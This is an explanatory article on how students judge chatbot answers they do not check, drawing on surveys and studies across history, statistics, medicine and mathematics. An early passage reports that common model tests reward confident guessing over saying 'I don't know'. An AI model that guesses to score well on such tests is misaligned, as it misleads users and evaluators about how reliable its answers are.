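# How students judge chatbot answers they do not check, in the humanities and the sciences

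## What does it mean to judge an answer without checking it?

Students at school and university now put questions from nearly every subject to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These programs answer in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. Suppose a first-year student has two pieces of homework. For history, she asks a chatbot why the British Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. It gives her four tidy paragraphs about Robert Peel, the famine in Ireland and the campaign for free trade. For mathematics, she asks how likely two dice are to add up to nine or more, and it gives her a short calculation that ends in 5/18. She reads both answers, notices nothing odd, and copies them into her notes.

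Both may well be right (5/18 is), but she has checked neither. Checking means testing an answer against something outside it, such as a source, a calculation, an experiment or a knowledgeable person. Rereading the answer, however carefully, does not count. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a paper about scientific publishing, explains that generated text is plausible, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it is also reliable.

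A student who doesn't check an answer judges it by cues, which are features such as length, fluency or a confident tone that people take as signs that an answer is correct. A cue can be as slight as an odd phrase. One participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders see ChatGPT, could sometimes spot an error because "I feel like that was a weird way to say it". Other participants relied on what they already knew about the topic or looked things up on Google. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students often use intuition in place of systematic verification.

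Odd phrasing is a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong, because a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that spelling follows patterns a model can learn, but an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday does not, so a model may write a well-formed sentence that gives the wrong date. The usual tests of models also encourage guessing, because they award a point for a correct guess and nothing for "I don't know".

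### Correctness, quality and what studies measure

Perceived correctness is how likely a person thinks an answer is to be right. Actual correctness is whether it is right, and somebody has to establish that independently of the person judging. Perceived quality is a person's overall rating of an answer, which may mix correctness with clarity, completeness and usefulness. A student might give an answer about the Corn Laws five stars for its organisation while having only a vague opinion about whether it is true.

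Researchers have long known that an overall rating of an answer is a poor substitute for a judgement of its correctness. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons for language models from the history of machine translation, warns that raters who must combine many qualities into one score put fluency ahead of factual accuracy. Separate scales help less than one might hope, because their scores tend to rise and fall together. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) likewise reports that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors.

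Studies of students differ in which of these things they measure. Opinion surveys record what students say about chatbots in general and about their own habits. In April 2026, for example, 43% of 899 British student users told King's College London that they usually or always check AI output. Such surveys do not cover particular answers, so they cannot show whether anyone judged one correctly.

Other studies collect ratings of particular answers. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, showed 24 undergraduates answers to ten questions on digital logic from GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku, and asked separately which answer they preferred and which they believed correct. Another model then marked the answers against the official solutions. On seven of the questions every answer was wrong, but students still labelled a wrong answer correct in 68% of their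 judgements on those seven. The students knew which model had written each answer, so the models' reputations may have influenced them. Because the models gave no right answers to those seven questions, the figure shows how readily these students accepted errors, but not whether they would have accepted right answers any more readily.

In a planted-error test, researchers program mistakes into a chatbot instead of waiting for it to make them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics, in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* The 177 learners could use a textbook and a search engine, and earned a small bonus for reporting problems. Their chance of reporting an error was about 15%, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). This design doesn't separate noticing an error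 from reporting it or from checking the answer. A learner who noticed a mistake but did not report it counts as having missed it, and a learner who found it in the textbook was checking, not judging by reading.

### Technical and non-technical subjects

Most set questions in technical subjects, such as mathematics, physics or engineering, have one answer that a person can work out or test. Answers in non-technical subjects, such as history or literature, mix facts that a reader can look up with interpretation that nobody can mark simply right or wrong.

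The division is rough. The Corn Laws answer contains a year, some names and perhaps a quotation from Peel, each of which is either accurate or not, but historians can reasonably differ on how much weight the famine deserves against the free-trade campaign. Science has unsettled explanations too. Physicists have argued since the nineteenth century about why ice is slippery, and a chatbot's answer to that question is more like the Corn Laws answer than the dice answer.

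Judging an answer depends on whether the question has a fixed answer and how much work it takes to test it. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that tasks differ widely in how hard an answer is to verify compared with how hard it is to produce. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists easy tests such as running a piece of code, using a calculator and clicking on a link to see whether the page exists. Links appear in history as well as physics, and following one in a history essay may take seconds, while checking a page of algebra may take an hour. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. "Non-technical" has the same defect as a category, because it groups a quotation from an unpublished letter, which is hard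 to test but testable, with a reading of a poem that no archive would settle.

Calculations and factual questions still differ somewhat, even when both have fixed answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to rewrite models' explanations to make errors easier to spot, using language models in place of human readers. In mathematics, it helped to compare an answer with alternative answers to the same question and flag where they disagreed. This brought no consistent gain on factual questions, where it worked better to have a stronger model check the claims one by one. They suggest that the steps of a calculation can contradict one another and so expose a mistake, while a factual claim, such as the year in a history answer, can be wrong without any contradiction and needs outside evidence.

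How hard an answer is to test also depends on who is testing it. Anyone who thinks of listing the 36 possible rolls can confirm 5/18 in a minute or two, but a novice, a person who knows too little about the subject to produce or test the answer unaided, cannot. In mathematics, it can therefore be hard to tell whether an answer went unchecked, because a capable reader may rework the problem while appearing only to read. When Zhu and colleagues showed 19 undergraduates the final answers to competition problems without any working, the students judged 84% of them correctly, presumably by solving the problems themselves.

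### Four outcomes of a judgement

A student who accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one has judged correctly. Accepting a wrong answer is a false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is a false rejection. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. Student A accepts all 100. Student B accepts 81 of the 90 right answers and 3 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
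| Right answers accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Right answers rejected (false rejections) | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false acceptances) | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 7 |
| Correct judgements in all | 90 | 88 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | about 3.6% |

A has a higher total than B, even though A caught no errors and B caught seven. If B checks the 16 rejected answers in a textbook, seven will turn out to be wrong, compared with one or two in 16 answers picked at random. Whether B's habits are better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. B avoids seven false acceptances but makes nine false rejections, so B's habits are better if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. That condition seems easy to meet for homework, since looking something up after a false rejection often takes no more than a few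 minutes.

B's advantage comes from discrimination, which is how well a person's judgements separate right answers from wrong ones. Greater suspicion alone would not produce it, because if a student rejected 16 answers at random, on average 10% of the remaining 84 would still be wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same distinction using signal detection theory, a set of methods from psychology for analysing decisions on uncertain evidence. It separates discrimination from response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality.

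Zhu and colleagues show why overall agreement is misleading with the example of a rater who accepts every answer from a model that is 90% accurate. Their own measure gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones. A simplified version averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Student A accepts all the right answers and rejects none of the wrong ones, which gives 50%, the expected score from flipping a coin. Student B accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, which gives 80%.

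As chatbots improve, overall agreement becomes a worse measure of whether a student can spot errors. If the chatbot is right 99 times in 100 and both students keep the same habits, A makes 99 correct judgements and B about 90, so a gap of two has become a gap of nine in favour of the student who notices nothing. Some settings already have accuracy of that order. In the British classroom trial behind *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, and flagged factual errors in five. That count excludes any errors the tutors missed, but if it is accurate, a pupil who believed every draft would have been right about 99.9% of the time without any ability to spot mistakes.

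The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Across the seven models that Zhu and colleagues compared, the more accurate models tended to give explanations that were less helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because the wrong answers were harder to recognize. The raters were again language models. Their ratings agreed only moderately with those of the researchers' 19 undergraduates on 40 mathematics problems, so the result is only suggestive for human readers.

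Overtrust means relying on a chatbot more than its accuracy on the question at hand warrants. Student A's trust is not foolish in general, but accepting every answer becomes overtrust on the kinds of question where the chatbot is right only half the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, as switching away from a correct decision after receiving wrong advice. Such switches are easy to count in an experiment, but the definition only applies to people who already have an answer, and novices often don't.

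### Confidence, calibration and AUC

Accepting or rejecting an answer is a coarse response, and some researchers instead ask people how confident they are, as a percentage. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To compute the calibration error, a researcher sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it. Say a student is 95% confident about 60 answers, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 60% confident about another 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. The calibration error doesn't show that the student was overconfident in the first band and underconfident in the second.

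AUC ("area under the curve") measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a student's confidence is 90% and 70% for two right answers, and 80% and 60% for two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

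A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, someone who reports 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Student A would get these scores by correctly estimating the chatbot's overall accuracy while still being unable to tell which ten answers are wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied both measures to adults in the United States recruited online, not to a student sample. In the main comparison, 122 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all since replaced, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own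 answers, which participants never saw, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would look overconfident on these questions. The AUC is less open to this objection because it depends on how the confidence ratings are ordered, not on how high they are.

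Physics students may be no better than the American adults at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), 27 students who received correct feedback from a language model rated its correctness at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and nine who received incorrect feedback rated theirs at 4.0. The test statistic for that comparison converts to an AUC of about 0.61, close to the adults' figure. Because one group had only nine students, the true value could as easily be 0.5 as 0.7.

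## How often do students check, and do they notice errors in ordinary use?

Most British students who use AI say they don't always check its output, so their ability to spot wrong answers matters. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain in April 2026. It asked the 899 who used AI how often they check or verify its output before using it, "for example, checking original sources or references". Of these, 15% answered "always", 28% "usually", 37% "sometimes", 15% "rarely" and 4% "never". The headline of Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) rounds the 43% who answered "always" or "usually" up to half.

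Most users (85%) had also used AI content that turned out to have a problem. Factual errors were the most common problem (37%), followed by made-up sources, quotes or statistics (31%) and missing nuance or context (30%). When asked how much trouble this had caused, 45% called it a moderate or serious problem, while the other 55% called it a minor inconvenience or no real problem.

These figures include only errors that students found out about. A student who copied a wrong date into an essay and never learned it was wrong had nothing to report. Students can tell that a paragraph is bland by reading it, but an invented reference looks real until somebody searches for it. Since 56% of the students use AI at least a few times a week, many of the nearly two-thirds of users who reported no factual errors probably received some without noticing.

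*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates that the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned in December 2025. In the poll, 95% used AI in some way, and 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% in the previous survey. The most common use for assessed work, at 61%, was asking it to explain a concept. Students presumably do this when they don't understand the concept well, which is also when they are least able to judge the explanation.

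The poll also asked how students combine AI with other sources, such as webpages, textbooks and lecture notes. About 37% rely more on AI, including 8% who mostly use AI and rarely use anything else. That 8% can hardly be checking much, since they rarely use the sources they would need to check against.

Worry about errors is falling. In the 2025 survey, 51% of students gave false results as a reason for using AI less, compared with 35% in the 2026 survey. Chatbots improved over the same period, so students may be right to worry less, but the poll can't show whether their worry fell faster than the error rate. Only 25% of arts and humanities students agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 42% of all respondents, though they were judging overall quality, not correctness.

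School pupils are less confident in their own judgement. *Teaching the AI-native generation* (Tomescu, 2025) describes an Oxford University Press survey of 2,000 British pupils aged 13 to 18. Eighty per cent used AI for schoolwork, but only 47% felt confident that they could identify accurate AI-generated information. Another 32% said they couldn't tell whether AI content was true, and 21% were unsure. Nobody tested whether the confident pupils could do this, so some of them may be no better at it than the rest.

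The 80% probably includes many occasional users. Oxford University Press has since questioned almost 4,000 teenagers (*New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork*, 2026), and only 24% of them regularly use AI for homework (First News, *Do you prefer to use AI to help with schoolwork*, 2026). In the United States, seven in ten of 1,017 teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and 63% of those users have it give them an answer (Zimmermann, *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*).

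### Planted errors in a statistics course

Surveys depend on what students remember and are willing to admit. Li and colleagues instead planted errors in a statistics chatbot's replies and recorded what learners did. The learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a mistake. They were college students and adult learners working through practice problems on a site resembling Coursera, the online course platform. They could ask the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, and a button under every reply let them report a problem. Most homework gives students less encouragement to catch errors than this study did, since nobody pays them a bonus for finding them.

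The errors also lowered learners' scores on practice problems. Participants who encountered them got 25% to 30% of the problems right, according to Stevens News, while a control group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

This gap helps show whether learners failed to notice the errors or noticed but didn't report them. Suppose that everyone who noticed an error did as well as the control group, and that everyone who believed it got the problem wrong. Then about 56% of learners must have believed the error for accuracy to fall from about 63% to about 28%. The other 44% noticed it, nearly three times the 15% who reported one. The true share who believed it would be higher if some of them got the problem right anyway, and lower if some learners noticed the error but could not work out the correct method, which is quite possible for beginners. More learners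 may therefore have noticed errors than reported them, but such a large drop would be hard to explain if most had noticed.

Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, meaning without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But they would have had to differ a great deal to produce a gap this large. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result does not depend on how often a particular model goes wrong and remains relevant as models improve. It does depend on how noticeable the errors were, and real ones may be easier or harder to spot.

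Chatbot errors lowered performance more for women and for learners who knew less statistics at the start. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can do the work. A learner who fails a problem after following a wrong explanation may well conclude that she can't do statistics.

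Participants gave several reasons for not checking. Some checked other sources only if the chatbot contradicted something they already knew. This can work for someone who knows a fair amount of statistics, but a beginner knows little that a wrong answer could contradict, and a beginner with a misconception may doubt a right answer. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Tiffany Li, the study's first author, adds that people trust chatbots because they sound eloquent and confident. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often.

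Li suggests keeping such chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics and are preparing for a test. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, have since tried making the chatbot's answers shorter or less certain instead.

### Medical students and school pupils

Taylor, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Classroom*, observed 45 second-year students at the University of Leicester in seven sessions between January and March 2024. Nearly all were studying medicine, and they worked in small groups to answer workbook questions about clinical cases. Most preferred ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers took notes on 30 hours of classes, collected 114 screenshots and held four focus groups. The students knew that ChatGPT made mistakes, but the observers rarely saw anyone compare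 its answers with another source.

Students mainly turned to ChatGPT when they were stuck. One described using it after going through all the lecture slides without finding the answer. Students know little about such questions and have nothing at hand to check the answer against. The observers recorded one clear error, in which ChatGPT described the binding of protamine, a drug that counteracts the blood thinner heparin, as reversible. The error was noticed only because the lecture had covered the correct mechanism.

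Another student had stopped checking because ChatGPT matched the slides "pretty much every time". But students can only compare its answers with the slides on questions the slides cover. ChatGPT may do worse on the questions the slides leave out, which were the ones students most needed it for.

A tutor reviewed every answer before the students could leave, which gave them some protection. Groups that worked closely together argued about ChatGPT's answers, while less cooperative groups often accepted them without discussion. A student revising alone has neither a tutor nor a group. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that two of the researchers were the students' own tutors and that the team encouraged chatbot use at first. Students may have checked less than usual because they knew a tutor would check the answers for them.

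Doubts about accuracy don't necessarily stop students from using a chatbot. In *Perceptions, Usage, and Educational Impact of ChatGPT Among Medical Students in Germany*, Fußhöller, Lechner and colleagues (2025) surveyed students between May and August 2024. Of the 84 who completed the survey, 76% had used ChatGPT for their medical studies, but only 42% said they trusted its results. Of the 75 who answered a question about concerns, 55 mentioned inaccurate information. Frequent users tended to trust ChatGPT more (a correlation of 0.37), either because good experiences build trust or because people who trust it use it more. Students also used it more before exams, when they have the least time to check. Another 231 people started the survey but didn't finish it, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

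Science students describe a similar conflict between caution and time. Zhou (2026), in *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, interviewed 21 students aged 15 to 18 at two schools in Southwest China between April and June 2025. All had used AI for science for at least three months. Twenty trusted it more for some tasks than others. They generally trusted it for brainstorming, summaries and outlines, and were warier when a task needed precise reasoning or an experimental design. One student would use its ideas in a general essay about science but wouldn't fully trust it to design an experiment to verify Newton's second law.

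The stakes mattered as well. Another student never simply trusted AI answers to practice problems for the college entrance exam, but was more willing to trust them for homework that the teacher wouldn't grade carefully. This caution differs from that of the student with the Newton experiment. The chatbot may be just as likely to be wrong about the homework, but a mistake there has less serious consequences.

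All 21 students Zhou interviewed compared answers with what they already knew, and 17 also described going to textbooks, websites, teachers or classmates. Only going to another source counts as checking. One student who had memorised the process of photosynthesis noticed that an explanation had swapped its two stages, but students with weaker knowledge said they could detect only obvious errors. Students who meant to check often ran out of time. One put question marks next to doubtful passages before a deadline, to look them up later, and usually forgot. Zhou did not test any of the answers the students had accepted, so the interviews are evidence of when students decide to check, but not of how many errors they miss.

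### When is a check worth the time?

A student who leaves an answer unchecked is not necessarily careless, because checking takes time and most checks of a good chatbot find nothing. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss if the student misses it, and c the cost of the check. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as minutes. Without a check, the student expects to lose p × L. With one, she pays c and still loses L whenever the check fails to find an error, so she expects to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore the better choice when

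p × d × L > c

Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and a missed error leads to an hour of extra work. Then a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Clicking on a link to see whether a source exists is quick enough, but reworking a page of algebra is not. The more accurate the chatbot, the less time a check saves. At the error rate that tutors found in the British trial of LearnLM, the same check would save four seconds, which is less time than it takes to find the right page of a textbook.

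The rule also explains some habits that look lazy. The Chinese student who distrusted AI on exam problems but not on casual homework was responding to L. If a misunderstanding would waste ten hours of exam preparation instead of one hour of homework, the 2.4 minutes become 24. A deadline raises c because time is worth more before it than after.

It leaves out some benefits and harms of checking. A student may learn something from the textbook page even when the chatbot was right, but a novice may misread the page and reject a right answer. L should also include losses to other people, such as the harm to patients if a future doctor learns something false about protamine.

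The argument depends on a sound estimate of p for the question at hand, and error rates vary widely. University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* reports errors in 40% to 54% of conversations about problem scenarios, but in 6% to 27% of those about short-answer questions. Rates can differ even between similar tasks. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), Gemini could see children's screens as it helped them with Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. It told one child that the blocks were nested correctly when they were not. Gemini missed a mistake or diagnosed one that didn't exist in 14 of 124 coded cases in a pilot (11%), and in 419 of 1,170 in classrooms (36%).

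The table applies the rule to these rates, again assuming an 80% chance of finding an error and a loss of 60 minutes. The law figures are for whole conversations, so in those rows the last column shows the time worth spending on checking a conversation, not a single answer.

| Setting | Share with errors | Time a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM's drafts in the British trial | 0.14% | 4 seconds |
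| Law chatbot, short-answer questions | 6–27% | 3–13 minutes |
| Law chatbot, problem scenarios | 40–54% | 19–26 minutes |
| Gemini with Scratch, pilot | 11% | 5 minutes |
| Gemini with Scratch, classroom | 36% | 17 minutes |

A student can know a chatbot's correct overall error rate and still make the wrong decision about what to check. Suppose a medical student asks 100 questions, 80 of which are covered by the lecture slides. The chatbot gets 2% of those 80 wrong and 17% of the other 20. The overall error rate is 5%, so if a check takes five minutes, by the rule the student shouldn't check anything. But checking an answer to one of the 20 harder questions saves about eight minutes on average. Checking all 20 would take 100 minutes and save an average of 163. The Leicester student who compared ChatGPT with the slides was testing only the easier kind of question, so in this example would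 have estimated an error rate near 2%.

Students also need many checks to establish that p is low. If a student checks 20 answers and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate of 5%, she would need to check about 60 answers in a row without finding an error, all on the same kind of question and with a method that never misses one. Few students will do that for one kind of question, let alone for every subject they study. They also can't estimate the rate well from how an answer looks, if they are like the American adults whose confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers.

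Students who rely on their general impression of a chatbot overestimate its accuracy, because they count the errors they miss as correct answers. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and a student notices 15% of its errors, which is about the share that Li and colleagues' learners reported. The chatbot will seem to her to be wrong only 3% of the time. She will then think a check is worth less than a minute and a half, when it is worth almost ten minutes.

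## Are chatbot answers rated higher in history and literature than in mathematics and science?

There is no good evidence that students rate chatbot answers about history or literature higher than equally accurate answers about mathematics or science. To settle the question, a study would have to show the same students answers in both kinds of subject, with a known share of errors in each, and compare the ratings. Few studies compare subjects. Sadiq (2025), in *Impact of ChatGPT in the Educational Field*, reviewed about 45 sources on how students use ChatGPT in the sciences and the humanities, and reports that most covered a single discipline. Comparing separate studies of engineering and history students is a weak substitute, because the students, teachers and methods also differ.

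### Predictions by pupils in Manila

In the closest thing to a direct comparison, *GPT Gets Quizzed*, Tan, Ramos and colleagues (2025) asked 53 Grade 12 pupils at De La Salle University's school in Manila to predict ChatGPT's performance on the SAT, an American test for university applicants. The pupils guessed how many questions out of ten it would get right in each of eight areas, four in language and four in mathematics. Of the pupils, 27 were specialising in science and technology, 15 in business and 11 in the humanities and social sciences.

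The researchers put 120 questions in each subject to GPT-3.5, the free version at the time, and asked each question four times. They report that it got 59.6% right in language and 56.4% in mathematics. The pupils had overestimated it in every language area except finding evidence in a passage, which was its best of the four. They had underestimated it in every mathematics area except problem solving and data analysis, which was its worst of the four.

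Pupils overestimated GPT-3.5 in language and underestimated it in mathematics, but this doesn't show that they expected it to do better in language. A pupil who predicted the same score in all eight areas, say 5.6 out of ten, could have produced the same pattern. GPT-3.5's language scores were uneven, so one very good area may have hidden three that were weaker than its mathematics.

The accuracy figures have a problem too. For one batch of 40 questions per subject, the researchers told ChatGPT to give only the answer. Its mathematics score was so low that they ran the batch again without the instruction. They say that they left the answer-only runs out of both averages. However, the four mathematics results they list (55.6%, 72.5%, 31.3% and 66.3%) average 56.4% only if the answer-only 31.3% counts. Treating both subjects alike changes the comparison:

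| GPT-3.5's accuracy on SAT questions | Language | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 59.6% | 56.4% |
| Without the answer-only runs | 59.6% | 64.8% |
| With the answer-only runs | 57.3% | 56.4% |

Students rarely forbid a chatbot to show its working, so the middle row is the most realistic. Mathematics is ahead in that row, but with 120 questions in each subject, a five-point gap could easily be chance. The paper's conversion to an SAT score, which gives ChatGPT about 37 marks out of 58 in mathematics, also fits the higher figure. The pupils therefore underestimated its mathematics by more than the paper reports.

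The study is also limited to 53 pupils at one school and an outdated model. Every question had a fixed answer, and the language questions covered grammar and reading comprehension, not history or the interpretation of literature. Most importantly, the pupils predicted scores without reading the answers. Someone who expects ChatGPT to get five questions out of ten right may still accept all ten answers after reading them.

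### Judgements of answers in five domains

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online, mostly non-experts, to judge actual answers from language models in five domains: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions from basic to graduate level, and tasks that transform information, such as rearranging a conference timetable. Participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or an avoidance of the question, or said they were unsure.

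The researchers looked in each domain for a safe range of difficulty, where models rarely erred and people rarely accepted the errors that remained. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. In geography, science and the transformation tasks, people accepted wrong answers too often even when the questions were easy.

The models made more errors on harder questions. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. They would have done better to treat difficulty as a warning, since it predicted the models' errors fairly well. The models dated from 2020 to 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but people may well still fail to use difficulty as a warning.

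The two safe domains, one of numbers and one of words, both have answers that are easy to test. Anyone can confirm that "ngiotuq" unscrambles to "quoting" by matching seven letters. To confirm which is the largest city within 98 kilometres of Altea, in Spain, most people would need a map and a table of populations. A history answer full of names and dates is similarly hard to check, so readers will probably accept its errors about as readily as those in a geography answer. This is a guess, because none of the five domains included history or literature.

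### A student's field is not the subject of the question

Surveys by field of study seem to have much larger samples. For *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT* (2025), Ravšelj, Keržič and colleagues surveyed 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories between October 2023 and February 2024. About 71% had used ChatGPT. Among users who answered the relevant questions, 41% agreed that it can provide reliable information and 38% were satisfied with its accuracy. Students of applied sciences were more satisfied than students in other fields on every statement about satisfaction.

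The survey recorded what students were studying, not what they had asked about, so comparing satisfaction across fields may not show whether students rate chatbot answers higher in the humanities. Almost 32% of applied science students often used ChatGPT for help with programming, compared with 10% of social science students, while arts and humanities students were more likely to use it for creative writing, proofreading and translation. An engineer who is pleased with working code and a historian who is disappointed by a list of essay ideas are rating different things. The researchers also used a convenience sample, recruited through classrooms and university notices.

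The Higher Education Policy Institute's poll, in which arts and humanities students were less likely than others to expect AI-generated content to get a good grade, comes closer because it asked about their own subject. Yet even this question can't separate the subject from the person answering. Students who know a subject well may be stricter about it, partly because they notice more errors. Suppose that history and physics students rate equally accurate answers in both subjects out of five, and that each group is stricter about its own:

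| | History answers | Physics answers |
|---|---|---|
| History students | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Physics students | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Averaged across both groups of students, history answers are rated higher than physics answers. A survey that asked students only about their own subject would show the opposite, with averages of 3.4 for history and 3.6 for physics. To detect this discrepancy, a study must have both groups rate both subjects.

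*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) asked the same people about several topics, but surveyed the British public rather than students. Between 63% and 70% said they trusted the accuracy of information from language models at least somewhat on each of five topics: public services, elections, climate change, health and law. Only 38% trusted advice about personal relationships. If people trusted chatbots far more on non-technical subjects than on technical ones, their trust on climate change and health would probably have differed more from their trust on elections and law. This is only mild evidence against a difference at school or university, because science questions there often involve a calculation.

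### Were chatbots really better with words?

Students might reasonably rate history answers higher if those answers were more often right. Chatbots of 2023 and earlier did make strange mistakes with numbers. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may still fail when a user asks it to add 3913 and 92. Mathematics scores also depended heavily on how the user put the question. On the same 40 SAT mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 scored 31% when Tan and colleagues told it to give only the answer and 66% when it could show its working. The instruction made almost no difference on the language questions, where it scored 51% and 49%. A pupil who asked for only the answer would have had a much worse impression of its mathematics than one who let it show its working.

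Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international test for schools. It got 82% right overall, compared with 67% for adults recruited online, but it did worse than the adults on the problems that people find easy.

Chatbots have since become much better at technical subjects. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that used a 26-question test on graphs of motion. GPT-4 had a median score of 11, while GPT-5 could score 24. In July 2026, AFP reported that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Even if chatbots were once better with words, students now have little reason to think that a good one is weak at set problems in mathematics.

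None of this gives an error rate for history. A system that solves olympiad problems may still attribute a quotation to the wrong minister, and questions of interpretation have no single correct answer. Marks are also an imperfect guide to accuracy, because an assignment that rewards well-organised text will favour a chatbot whether or not its facts are right. Sadiq cites a review of 69 experiments in which ChatGPT improved students' academic performance more in the arts and humanities than in science and technology. The reviewers warned that such gains may partly reflect how courses assess students.

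### A reputation for bad arithmetic

Many people believe chatbots are good with words and bad with numbers. Tan and colleagues interviewed four language professors and four mathematics professors. All four language professors thought ChatGPT was more reliable in language than in mathematics, and the mathematicians generally agreed. One mathematician had repeatedly seen it fail at basic trigonometry and called it a "sophisticated parrot". Another, who knew some computer science, argued that grammar is present in the statistics of word order, whereas mathematics needs a model of logic that ChatGPT lacks.

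The argument is plausible but leads to poor predictions. GPT-3.5 did at least about as well on the SAT's mathematics questions as on its language questions once it could show its working. The language professors overestimated it by two or three questions out of ten in most language areas, while the mathematicians' average predictions were within two questions of its actual scores. Each group had four people, and individual predictions ranged from 0 to 10, so these averages are weak evidence. The professors' reasons are more informative, because they show that people can judge a chatbot's ability from bad experiences or from a theory of how it works, without comparing its results in the two subjects.

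Research on how people generalise helps explain why such a reputation might stick to one subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 sets that covered mathematics, literature, law and many other subjects.

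For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model on these data to predict when people would. It predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry is very likely to change what people expect on a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom does not affect what they expect in arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux note that people in this study carried conclusions over from mathematics to physics but not to literature, and suggest that people see ability in mathematics and physics as related. So a student who catches a chatbot getting a sum wrong may trust it less on physics but still trust what it says about *Macbeth*.

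Wrong answers also seem to change people's estimates more often than right ones. In the trained model, the average chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If that holds for students, a chatbot can lose its reputation in mathematics more easily than regain it, and some students who saw GPT-3.5 fail at arithmetic may still distrust its successors.

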